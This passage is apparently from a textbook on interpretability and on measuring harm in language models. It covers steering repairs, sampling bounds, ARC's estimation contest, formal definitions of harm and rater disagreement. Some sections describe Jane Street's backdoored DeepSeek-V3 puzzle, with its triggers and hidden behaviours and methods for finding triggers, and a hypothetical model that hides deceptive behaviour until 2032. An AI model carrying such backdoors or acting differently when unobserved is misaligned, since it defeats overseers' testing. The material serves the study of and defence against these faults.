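The formula assumes that the slope stays about the same from the feature's actual level to its average. That can fail when the model gives one answer almost all of the probability. A small change to the feature then barely affects the output, so the slope is close to zero, even though removing the feature altogether might change the answer. Steering can rule out features that the formula wrongly flagged, but it can't recover a feature that the formula ranked too low to be tested.

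Training can also cause a fault by weakening features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened most after training on bad advice. Several were related to being a helpful assistant, and experiments linked them causally to good behaviour. An investigator who looked only for features that had grown stronger would miss them.

In the health case, the researchers already knew the bad data was the root cause. The provocative feature helps explain how a narrow set of wrong answers affected so much else. Suppressing it reduces the bad behaviour, but the researchers did not test what else changes, such as the model's ability to write a fiery political speech on request.

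### When a correction breaks something else

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) arranges interpretability methods in the order of its title. Locating a fault does not guarantee that steering will work, and steering that works can still make the model worse in other respects. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) measured how often this happens.

They studied how language models choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. A probe checked the activations for signs of a particular kind of mistake, and the researchers steered the model only when it found them. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The decisions it was applied to turned out as follows:

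| Before steering | Right afterwards | Same mistake | New mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong decisions | 107 | 47 | 46 |
| 93 right decisions | 41 | – | 52 |

The gain of 55 is the 107 corrections minus the 52 right decisions that steering spoiled. It leaves out the 46 cases in which one mistake replaced another. For example, suppose steering makes the model ask a question instead of searching for flights. This corrects a mistake if the user forgot to say where they are flying from, replaces one mistake with another if the available tools can't handle the request and the model should have declined, and spoils a right decision if the user had already given every detail. Even when steering was used only if the probe was very confident, it spoiled more than half of the right decisions it was applied to.

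A fault can also be easy to detect but hard to correct. The probe's accuracy stayed level across the middle layers, while the effect of steering dropped sharply. On Mistral-7B, steering in the chosen direction produced 12 more correct decisions, but steering in random directions produced 29 more on average. Without that comparison, the gain of 12 would have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

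Before opening the test data for three other models, Li and Li set ten conditions that a correction had to meet to count as a repair. One was that they had to be confident that more than half of the mistakes changed by steering became right decisions. Qwen3-8B passed, with 38 of 52. The rates for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were 58% and 63%, but with so few cases the true rates could have been below half, so neither passed. The Qwen3-8B repair spoiled no right decisions, but Li and Li applied it to only six of them, and that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%.

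### Locating, repairing and certifying

One proposal would make debugging the main goal of interpretability and hold it to a stricter standard. Researchers would locate the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and certify the result on a bounded domain (an exactly defined set of inputs). Locating the mechanism would include searching for counterexamples, such as a miscounted letter when the rupee neurons are inactive. The repair would have to remove the fault throughout the domain without changing anything else there. To certify it, researchers would have to prove this for every input in the domain instead of testing a sample.

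Supporters compare the task to work on a web browser, where engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. They likewise do not expect a proof that a model will never produce harmful output.

Some domains are small enough to check completely. For example, a researcher could run every version of the question "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" with one number from 0.0 to 9.9 and the other from 0.00 to 9.99. There are 100 × 1,000 × 2 = 200,000 versions, counting both orders. The results would not show how the network handles the same question in different words. Larger domains need a proof based on the weights, and for these the proposal depends on methods that so far work mainly on small networks. Attention is a particular obstacle, so supporters suggest redesigning it, but that would not help with existing models.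 Some questions about even a two-layer network are as hard as the satisfiability problem.

A more practical objection is that someone has to choose the domain in advance. Nobody checking Opus 4.6 would have thought to choose English messages that resemble translations from Russian. Certification therefore seems most useful for narrow jobs with clear rules, such as ensuring that a model never calls a forbidden tool in a fixed set of situations. For most other faults, a statistical test like Li and Li's, but with more cases, is a more realistic standard.

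A certificate also guarantees only that a model meets its specification, and the specification may be flawed. For example, a proof that a model always gives the answer in the answer key would have certified the answer 48.

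## What a question about a network must specify before it has an answer

The question "Will this network produce harmful outputs?" has several meanings, so two researchers could study the same model, reach opposite answers and both be right. Even a perfect explainer could not answer it until someone chose a meaning. A separate problem is that an activation oracle's answer can change when a question is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same.

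### The parts of a complete question

Suppose a pharmacy uses a language model to answer customers' messages, and its manager wants to know whether the model will give harmful advice.

The manager first has to decide which system the question is about. The product consists of the bare model, the pharmacy's instructions and a filter that blocks some replies. If the bare model gives bad advice in 1 reply in 1,000 and the filter blocks 9 in 10 of those replies, the product gives bad advice in 1 reply in 10,000. Anyone who runs the model without the filter will get bad advice at the higher rate.

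The rate also depends on the inputs. Suppose the product gives bad advice in 1 of every 100,000 replies to ordinary messages, but in 1 of every 100 replies to messages meant to trick it. If 1% of messages are meant to trick it, the overall rate is about 1 in 9,000. If that share rises to 10%, the same model's overall rate is about 1 in 1,000.

"Will" could mean "at least once" or "often enough to matter". The manager also needs a rule for what counts as harmful advice, a rate the pharmacy can accept, and an agreement about what evidence would answer the question, since a test on last month's messages might satisfy the pharmacy but not a regulator.

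*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template with four blanks: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. One of its examples is the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in a search system's outputs (instances) in its current US deployment (population). A decision about whether to release a product needs a threshold as well. With one added, the complete question is whether

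P(M(x) meets H) < ε, for inputs x drawn from D.

M is the system, D the distribution of inputs, H the definition of a harmful output, and ε the highest acceptable rate of harmful outputs. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and P covers this randomness as well as the choice of input. For the pharmacy, M could be the chatbot with its instructions and filter, D the messages customers will send next month, H "recommends that an adult take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day", and ε one in a million. The formula doesn't include the evidence about the rate, so the manager still has to decide how confident to be that it is below ε.

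### From a concept to a score

The definition H usually takes the most work. "More than 4 grams of paracetamol" is much narrower than "harmful advice", and somebody had to choose it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a method that social scientists use to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term.
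2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody can observe.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures for finding and counting those things, such as instructions for human raters or a trained classifier.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult. To systematize it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. If a model compares old people to vermin once and to broken furniture twice, the output scores 3. The researchers must then decide who counts the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members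 of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training.

The second and third levels together make up an operational definition, a rule for which observations count as an instance of a concept. It helps to keep them apart because they fail in different ways. Suppose the pharmacy searches replies for any daily dose above 4 grams. The search wrongly flags "5 grams a day is dangerous" and misses "take ten 500 mg tablets a day". These are faults in the instrument, and a better search would fix them. But if the chatbot recommends 3 grams to a customer whose liver disease makes that dose unsafe, even a perfect search for doses above 4 grams won't find the error, so the pharmacy has to change the definition.

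The separation also lets more people take part. A person with a disability could object, without knowing how to program, that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Without a written definition, that person would have to read the code or the raters' instructions to work out what the researchers counted as demeaning.

Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to check whether a score measures what it should, drawing on earlier work that includes a 2021 paper by Jacobs and Wallach. One is to compare the score with measurements of a different concept. If the score for demeaning text closely tracks a score for hostile text of any kind, it may be measuring hostility. Another is to compare the score with an independent measurement of the same concept, such as one from a classifier that detects the same patterns the human raters look for.

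Many AI benchmarks skip the second level. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, which give crowdworkers only a broad definition. The workers then have to decide, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The same problem affects questions that sound purely technical, such as whether a model repeats its training data. If a model copies 40 tokens in a row, that counts as repetition when the minimum is 30 tokens but not when it is 50.

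Scores with the same name can also measure different things. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to get around a model's safeguards that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers often conclude that one system is safer than another from rates that are not comparable. For example, suppose every attempt on some model has a 1% chance of working. A team that tries each harmful request once will report a success rate of about 1%. A team that tries each request 100 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works will report about 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

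### Rarely and never

The claim that there is no x for which M(x) meets H is much stronger than the claim that the rate is below ε. Testing can disprove it by finding one bad output, but can't prove it, however many good outputs it finds. The claim also leaves out D, which suits a developer worried about attackers, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately and an average over ordinary messages is a poor guide to what they can achieve.

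Taken literally, though, the claim is false of almost any language model that picks its tokens at random. Every token has a probability above zero, so any prompt could produce any reply, including one that recommends 5 grams of paracetamol. Many products exclude the least likely tokens, which rules out some of these replies but not necessarily the harmful ones.

One way to make a safety claim exact is to say that no input gives more than a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Another is to limit the attacker, for example to 1,000 attempts using a particular method. The first version may be impossible to check. Even for a two-layer network, determining whether any input produces a given output can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

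### What 3,000 clean samples show

Questions about rates are easier because researchers can take samples. Suppose the pharmacy draws 3,000 messages at random from D, runs the chatbot on them and finds no reply that meets H. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and smaller for higher rates. The pharmacy can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n samples with no such reply give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

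The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. At ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 harmful replies a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the developer would need about 30 million samples with no harmful replies.

The bound also assumes that the instrument catches every harmful reply. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. And a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag about 30 of the 3,000, which somebody would have to read before concluding that none was harmful.

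The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to D. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Messages from 2026 contain almost no sign that the year is 2032, so a developer could test millions of them without seeing a failure. The bound would be correct for 2026, but a failure that was extremely rare then could become common in 2032.

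### Estimating a rate from the weights

Sampling is particularly bad at estimating rare events. With N samples and a small probability p, the typical error of the estimate is about √(p/N). If p is 1/(100N), the typical error is about 1/(10N), ten times p. Always guessing zero would give an error of only p. Once p drops below 1/N, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling.

Reading a network's internals could work better than sampling its outputs. For example, if a neuron has weights 1.5 and −2, and its two inputs are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the weighted sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so its average output is 2.5/√(2π), or about 1. The chance that the output exceeds 10, which is four standard deviations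 of the weighted sum, is about 1 in 32,000. Neither calculation requires running the neuron. A researcher who instead ran it on 3,000 random inputs would have about a 91% chance of seeing no output above 10.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. It approximates the distribution of activations at each layer by its averages, its correlations and a limited number of corrections to the bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes them.

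One test of the method estimated the probability that an output is above a threshold, in networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. The method used about as much computation as running a network on 5,695 inputs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The method had an error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000.

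These results apply only to untrained networks. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues conjecture that methods of this kind could match sampling on any network if they were also given a record of how training produced the weights, but nobody has shown this for trained networks.

The method also needs a more exact question than sampling does. A researcher who samples can use real messages and have a person judge the replies, but calculating the rate from the weights requires a mathematical description of both D and H. Wu and colleagues have one because their inputs are random numbers and their event is an output above 3. Nobody has such a description of pharmacy customers' messages or of harmful advice.

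### A contest with an exact question

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Wu and colleagues work, launched a public contest to improve on their method. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC would eventually like to know whether there are unusual situations in which a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control. Running the system on a huge number of inputs might not reveal this, because the system might recognise the tests. Both "unusual" and "undermine" would need definitions, so ARC chose a much simpler question for the contest. This table compares that question with the pharmacy's.

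| | Pharmacy | ARC contest |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot with its instructions and filter | Network with known random weights |
| Inputs | Customers' messages next month | Random numbers from a standard normal distribution |
| Quantity | Share of replies that recommend over 4 grams a day | Average output of each neuron in the last layer |
| Standard | Below one in a million | Smallest squared error within a limit on computation |
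| Evidence | A clean test on fresh messages, with agreed confidence | Comparison with the average over a very large sample |

The problem is still hard even though everything in the right-hand column is exact. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, notes that no simple formula gives the averages. In the second phase, each network had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and contestants could use about as much computation as running it on 65,000 inputs would take. They could sample inputs or read the weights, whichever worked better.

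ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely, but according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries in the first phase tended to use variations of sampling. That phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed in October 2026, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Because the question had a precise, undisputed meaning, the first phase showed clearly that reading the weights does not yet win on deep networks, even when the weights are random.

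Even this contest needed an operational definition of "amount of computation". A program counts the arithmetic operations that each entry performs, and ARC warned from the start that contestants could cheat it. At first, entries could also do arithmetic that the program didn't count, but the time this took counted against them. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned such arithmetic and listed ways of hiding it, adding that the list was not exhaustive.

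### Behaviour, representation and cause

A question must also specify whether it is about what a model does, what its activations represent or what causes its behaviour, because evidence about one often doesn't answer a question about another.

Model A is the earlier model that refuses dose questions from the public but answers doctors, because its "doctor" neuron cancels out its "dose" neuron. Model B is a copy in which the "doctor" neuron has no effect on refusals. Both models always refuse dose questions from the public, so their behaviour on those questions looks identical. A probe can detect from either model's activations whether the user is a doctor, so what they represent looks identical too. An experiment that sets the "doctor" neuron to 1 during a dose question from the public reveals the difference, because model A then answers and model B still refuses.

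That experiment identifies a cause, but the researcher would also need to know D to work out how often model A refuses in practice. If 5% of the people who ask about doses are doctors, model A refuses 95% of dose questions, and if half are, it refuses 50%.

"Does the model take the user's job into account?" could be a question about representation, behaviour or cause. For model B, the answer is yes if the question is about representation and no if it is about cause. Somebody who wants to know whether customers will get bad advice needs an answer about behaviour, while somebody who wants to repair the model needs one about cause.

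### Three models with unknown backdoors

The network that Jane Street built around a hash function was hard to solve, but solvers who had read its final layers had an exact goal, which was to find an input that makes the output 1. In February 2026 the firm set a puzzle with a less exact goal. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, and in a smaller warm-up model. Contestants had to find the inputs that triggered the hidden behaviour, but Jane Street was deliberately vague about what that behaviour was.

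In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026), one of the entrants, describes first asking the models to reveal a password or a code. Kruger's experience was in computer security, where puzzles of this sort usually hide one. The answer to each puzzle was instead a change in the model's behaviour under certain conditions.

Kruger then took a model's agreement to write "I hate you" 100 times as the sign that its behaviour had changed. All three large models normally refused, but each agreed after a particular instruction, such as "Current date: October 2025" for the first model. Kruger announced that all three were solved. Other months and years did not have the same effect, which made the finding look specific.

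The answers Jane Street released in May showed that Kruger was wrong about all three. A model trained to follow instructions will often comply with odd requests, whether or not it has a backdoor. Kruger concluded that tests like this need a careful check of how often the same behavior occurs in models without a backdoor.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the official answers. The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in English words when given the first 15 digits of pi, and about 15 people found this. Given a starting position for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules, the first large model worked out the next position. Three people found the full answer for that model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

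Kruger had already found the evidence for the Game of Life. An analysis of how Jane Street had changed the first model's weights pointed to the tokens "." and "O", the symbols for dead and living cells. Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead, because it looked more like a trigger.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a method that requires less guessing. The team behind *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* compared the warm-up model with the original from which Jane Street had made it, and exaggerated the difference in each altered weight:

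new weight = original + α × (altered − original)

If a weight was 0.50 before the alteration and 0.52 after it, setting α to 5 makes it 0.60. With a suitable α and an empty prompt, the model began writing out the golden ratio. The team then searched for inputs that made the model produce the same text without the exaggeration, and found several that mentioned pi.

This worked less well on the large models, which produced encyclopedia-like text in several languages and long repetitions. The team had no principled way to decide which outputs were anomalous. They eventually guessed that each backdoor made its model repeat one word endlessly, and that the first model's word was "ODE". They found inputs that had this effect, and two controls supported the guess. The same search found no reliable inputs of this kind for the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse at making one altered model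 repeat another's word. But the first model's actual backdoor was the Game of Life. The team had good evidence that certain inputs made this particular model repeat a word, but Jane Street had asked a different question.

Their evidence about the models' internals did not reveal the behaviour either. The changes to the first model's weights seemed to point to words about clean energy, which have no obvious connection with the Game of Life. A probe meant to detect deception scored harmless but unusual strings about the same as real triggers.

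*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a different false lead. When the first model's instructions included "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that checked passwords in plain text, a serious security flaw. Without that line, its code scrambled the password first. "Hello." also led to the flaw, but "bananas" did not. A contestant looking for the planted backdoor was right to discard this result, but someone asking whether the model produces harmful outputs would want to know about it.

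Jane Street's own answers do not fully describe the models' behaviour. The firm acknowledged that the warm-up trigger was broader than intended and often worked on any mention of pi. "The first 15 digits of pi" therefore correctly answers "What trigger did Jane Street try to plant?" but only partly answers "Which inputs make the model write out the golden ratio?"

Contestants could have defined the task more precisely by asking which inputs make an altered model's output differ from the original's by more than a chosen amount. They would still have had far too many inputs to try, and some of the differences they found would have been side effects of the training rather than backdoors.

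## Why people disagree about which outputs are harmful

A patients' group might object that the pharmacy's 4-gram definition of harmful advice leaves out most of what harms patients, including a curt refusal to someone in pain. The pharmacy and the group could agree on every fact about the chatbot and still disagree about which of its replies are harmful. A more careful operational definition would not end the dispute, because they disagree about which definition to use.

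### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

If two people disagree about whether an artist used oil paint or tempera, they mean the same thing by "oil paint", and a chemist can settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may have different ideas of what art is. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes about the proper use of a word never end, even though both sides have respectable arguments and evidence. Gallie's examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. A concept of this sort meets seven conditions:

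1. It is appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and has some appreciation of their criteria.
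6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar (an original model or tradition) whose authority they accept.
7. The competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

One person may judge how democratic a country is mainly by whether a majority can vote the government out, another by whether every citizen has an equal chance of holding office, and a third by how actively citizens take part in politics. All three can trace their view to the same long history of revolts and reforms against inequality. They will disagree about a country with free elections where hardly anybody takes part in politics between them, and no general rule determines who is using the word "democracy" best.

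Gallie thought the dispute could still be rational, because a new argument can give a wavering person a good reason to change sides, and people who are not persuaded can still recognise its force. The conditions about the exemplar and the competition are meant to rule out confusion, where people use one word for two things and only seem to disagree.

### Whether harm is contested, vague or ambiguous

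Ambiguity and vagueness also cause disagreements, but people can usually end those by agreeing on a definition. "Sensitive" is ambiguous, because a sensitive reply may be tactful or may contain private data, and speakers can fix this by saying which they mean. "Long" is vague, because no exact word count makes a reply long, but few people would mind if the pharmacy drew the line at 200 words. But if the pharmacy draws a line for "harmful", people who think it is in the wrong place will keep objecting and give reasons. A concept can be ambiguous, vague and contested at once. Gallie notes that a contested concept is ambiguous at first, because people have different descriptions in mind, and remains vague, because its proper use in one situation doesn't reliably show how to use it in the next.

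Harm easily meets some of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. People judge an output by how bad the result could be, how likely it is, who would suffer and whether they accepted the risk, and can reasonably rank these differently. What counts as harmful also changes. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of how language models treat disability, found that whether a term does harm depends on the culture and the period.

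Other conditions fit harm poorly. Harm is not an achievement, although one could apply the conditions to "a safe assistant", which developers do try to achieve. Harm also has no obvious exemplar, because the clear cases everybody accepts, such as poisoning, are not a tradition that each side claims to continue. Some evidence suggests that argument improves the concept. Kim and colleagues held workshops with over 100 people with disabilities, who pointed out harms, such as pitying replies, that earlier lists of AI harms had not spelled out for disability.

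Gallie admits that none of his examples fits the conditions perfectly, so a concept that fits them loosely can still qualify. Harm is at least contested in the weaker sense that competent speakers keep disagreeing about how the word should be used and have reasons for their views.

### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers define harm in different ways. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted. On this account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Another account compares the person's condition after the event with their condition before it. A third makes no comparison and counts an event as harmful if it puts somebody in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability.

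The accounts differ on whether some ordinary outputs are harmful. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer the maximum dose of a medicine, and the customer deliberately exceeds it and is injured. In another conversation, it refuses to talk to a person in distress. In a third, it truthfully tells a writer that their novel is not good enough to publish, and the writer is miserable for weeks.

| Output | Worse off than otherwise? | Worse off than before? | In a bad state because of it? |
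|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | No, if the customer would have read the same figure on the packet | Yes | Yes, if the answer helped to cause the injury |
| Refusal | Yes compared with a supportive reply, no compared with silence | Only if the distress gets worse | Only if the refusal adds to the distress |
| Wounding truth | No, if it saves the writer years of wasted effort | Yes, at first | Yes |

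Each account of harm has awkward consequences. Under the counterfactual account, a damaging output can count as harmless because something else would have done the same damage. If we compare people with how they were before, it is hard to object to a refusal that leaves someone as desperate as they were. If an output is harmful whenever it causes a bad state, nearly any painful truth is harmful.

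We can also use the table only if we know what happened afterwards. Evaluators usually have to judge a reply before anyone acts on it, so "harmful" has to mean something like "likely to cause harm". A reply that gives the correct maximum dose probably protects many more customers than it endangers, so few people would call it harmful in that sense, whatever happened to one customer.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm, a wrongful setback to a person's interests such as their health or livelihood, from offence, which involves unpleasant mental states such as disgust, shame or hurt feelings. The writer asked for an honest opinion and got one, so on this view the answer does no harm. But the distinction is harder to make when a mental state is itself a matter of health. Kim and colleagues describe a user with agoraphobia who asks for everything that could go wrong outdoors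 and gets a comprehensive list, which worsens their anxiety.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes another philosopher, Ben Bradley, who calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks better-behaved notions should replace it. Bradley found two problems especially serious. One is preemption, where a second cause would have produced the same result anyway, as with the figure on the packet. The other is distinguishing harming people from merely failing to benefit them, as with the refusal.

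If Bradley is right, the concept of harm is confused rather than contested in Gallie's sense. We could then ask separately whether an output makes injury more likely, upsets the user or withholds help. These are better questions for many purposes, but people would still disagree about how much each one matters. Laws and company policies also use the word "harm", so somebody has to interpret it. Beckers and colleagues point out that the European Union's proposed AI Act referred to "harm" or "harmful" over 25 times.

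### Two formal definitions

In 2022 two teams tried to rescue the concept with mathematics. Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. It compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action:

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given everything that did happen. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Taking the maximum with 0 means that possible outcomes worse than the actual one can't cancel out the harm.

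Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of those recover anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. The formula reflects this preference. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

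Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

The harm attributed to the refusal depends on the default. Suppose the person's wellbeing is 0.3 after the refusal, and would have been 0.3 with no chatbot and 0.7 after a supportive reply. The harm is 0 if the default is no chatbot, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if the default is a supportive reply. The pharmacy and the patients' group could therefore both use the formula correctly and still disagree because they chose different defaults.

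Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing, d, instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if both of these hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use tipping as an example. American waiters can expect a tip, so d includes one, and a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. Where waiters do not expect a tip, as in parts of Europe, d does not include one, and leaving nothing is harmless. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm often disagree about what a person is entitled to expect.

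Their definition also deals with preemption. In one of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so the simple counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, if we hold fixed the fact that the customer never read the packet, the injury would not have happened without the chatbot's answer. A correct answer can therefore do harm by this definition, even if giving it was the right policy.

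The teams disagree about accidents. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero because the doctor did just that. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues argue in reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple causal models. They also doubt that a single formula can cover every case, because "Did Alice harm Bob?" can refer to the direct or the overall effect of Alice's action. A second version of their formula follows only certain causal paths, which someone has to select.

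| What the user must supply | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each outcome | A utility for the person affected | A utility, usually the affected person's |
| Point of comparison | A default action | A default level of wellbeing |
| Causes | A causal model with no hidden common causes | A causal model, including which alternative actions were possible |

Whether an action counts as harmful can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues say that an action does "strict" harm only if the alternative would not have been worse. A self-driving car that swerves into a fence and injures its driver does no strict harm if the only alternative was a more serious crash. The same swerve does strict harm if the car could instead have warned the driver in time to avoid both crashes.

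These definitions help identify exactly where people disagree, but they do not supply the values or the defaults. They are also hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a causal model of what each customer would have done without its replies.

### How raters judge the same outputs

Developers often ask people to rate outputs and treat the result as the answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examined how much such ratings vary. It analysed ratings from 104 people in the United States, who all rated the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad replies. Most rating projects use only three to five people per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

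In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts were usually stricter. In 30% of conversations they chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

The chatbot is long out of date. Raters could also mark a reply "unsafe" for reasons other than harm, such as taking a political side or promoting a brand. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for low-quality work but say they could not fully separate sincere differences from error.

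The wording of the question may also contribute to the disagreement. In a second set of DICES conversations, raters had to say whether a reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, stereotypes and false claims. One of the replies, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), was "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find that considerate and another manipulative.

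More recent studies find systematic differences between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports 27,375 ratings that 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave to language models' replies. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them 27.9% more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

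Ratings also depend on who the raters think could be harmed. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which also studies ratings of AI images, reports that women gave higher average scores than men on both questions. Women's scores on the two questions were also closer together than men's.

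*ModelCitizens* (2025) found that Asian raters gave content about Asian people higher toxicity ratings than outsiders did, but Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women gave content about their own groups lower ratings than outsiders did. A developer therefore can't correct for an unrepresentative panel by assuming that the missing people would have objected more.

### How the counting rule changes the harm rate

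Even with a fixed panel, a developer has to turn conflicting ratings into a single rate. In this invented example, five raters judge ten replies from one model:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who call it harmful | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By majority vote, only replies 1 and 2 are harmful, so the harm rate is 20%. If one objection is enough, replies 1 to 7 are harmful and the rate is 70%. The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose three raters object to each of three replies from a second model, and nobody objects to the other seven. Its harm rate is 30% under either rule, so it looks worse than the first model by majority vote but much better if one objection is enough.

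A majority vote can overrule the people best placed to recognise a harmful output. Kim and colleagues give the example of a reply that tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. If only the two blind members of a five-person panel spot the danger, a majority vote labels the reply harmless. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that majority votes can erase minority viewpoints in this way and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it.

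Flagging a reply whenever any rater objects has the opposite weakness, because larger panels flag more replies. If each rater mistakenly objects to 3% of good replies, and the mistakes are independent, a panel of five will flag about 14% of those replies, and a panel of 104, as in DICES, about 96%.

DisaBench provides a real example. Two raters labelled each of 525 responses from three language models as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. All the raters had experience of disability, so this was not a disagreement between insiders and outsiders. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31. Agreement was lowest on pity, at 0.09, and highest on physical harm and stereotyping. A fifth rater decided the disputed cases. The published counts give four different harm rates:

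| Rule | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Both raters object | 12.8% |
| Both object, leaving out disputed responses | 17.5% |
| Fifth rater decides disputed responses | 23.6% |
| Either rater objects | 40.0% |

The three models ranked in the same order whether Kim and colleagues left out the disputed responses or used the fifth rater's decisions. A developer who only wants to know which model is better may therefore need less agreement about harm than one who wants to know whether the rate of harmful responses is acceptable.

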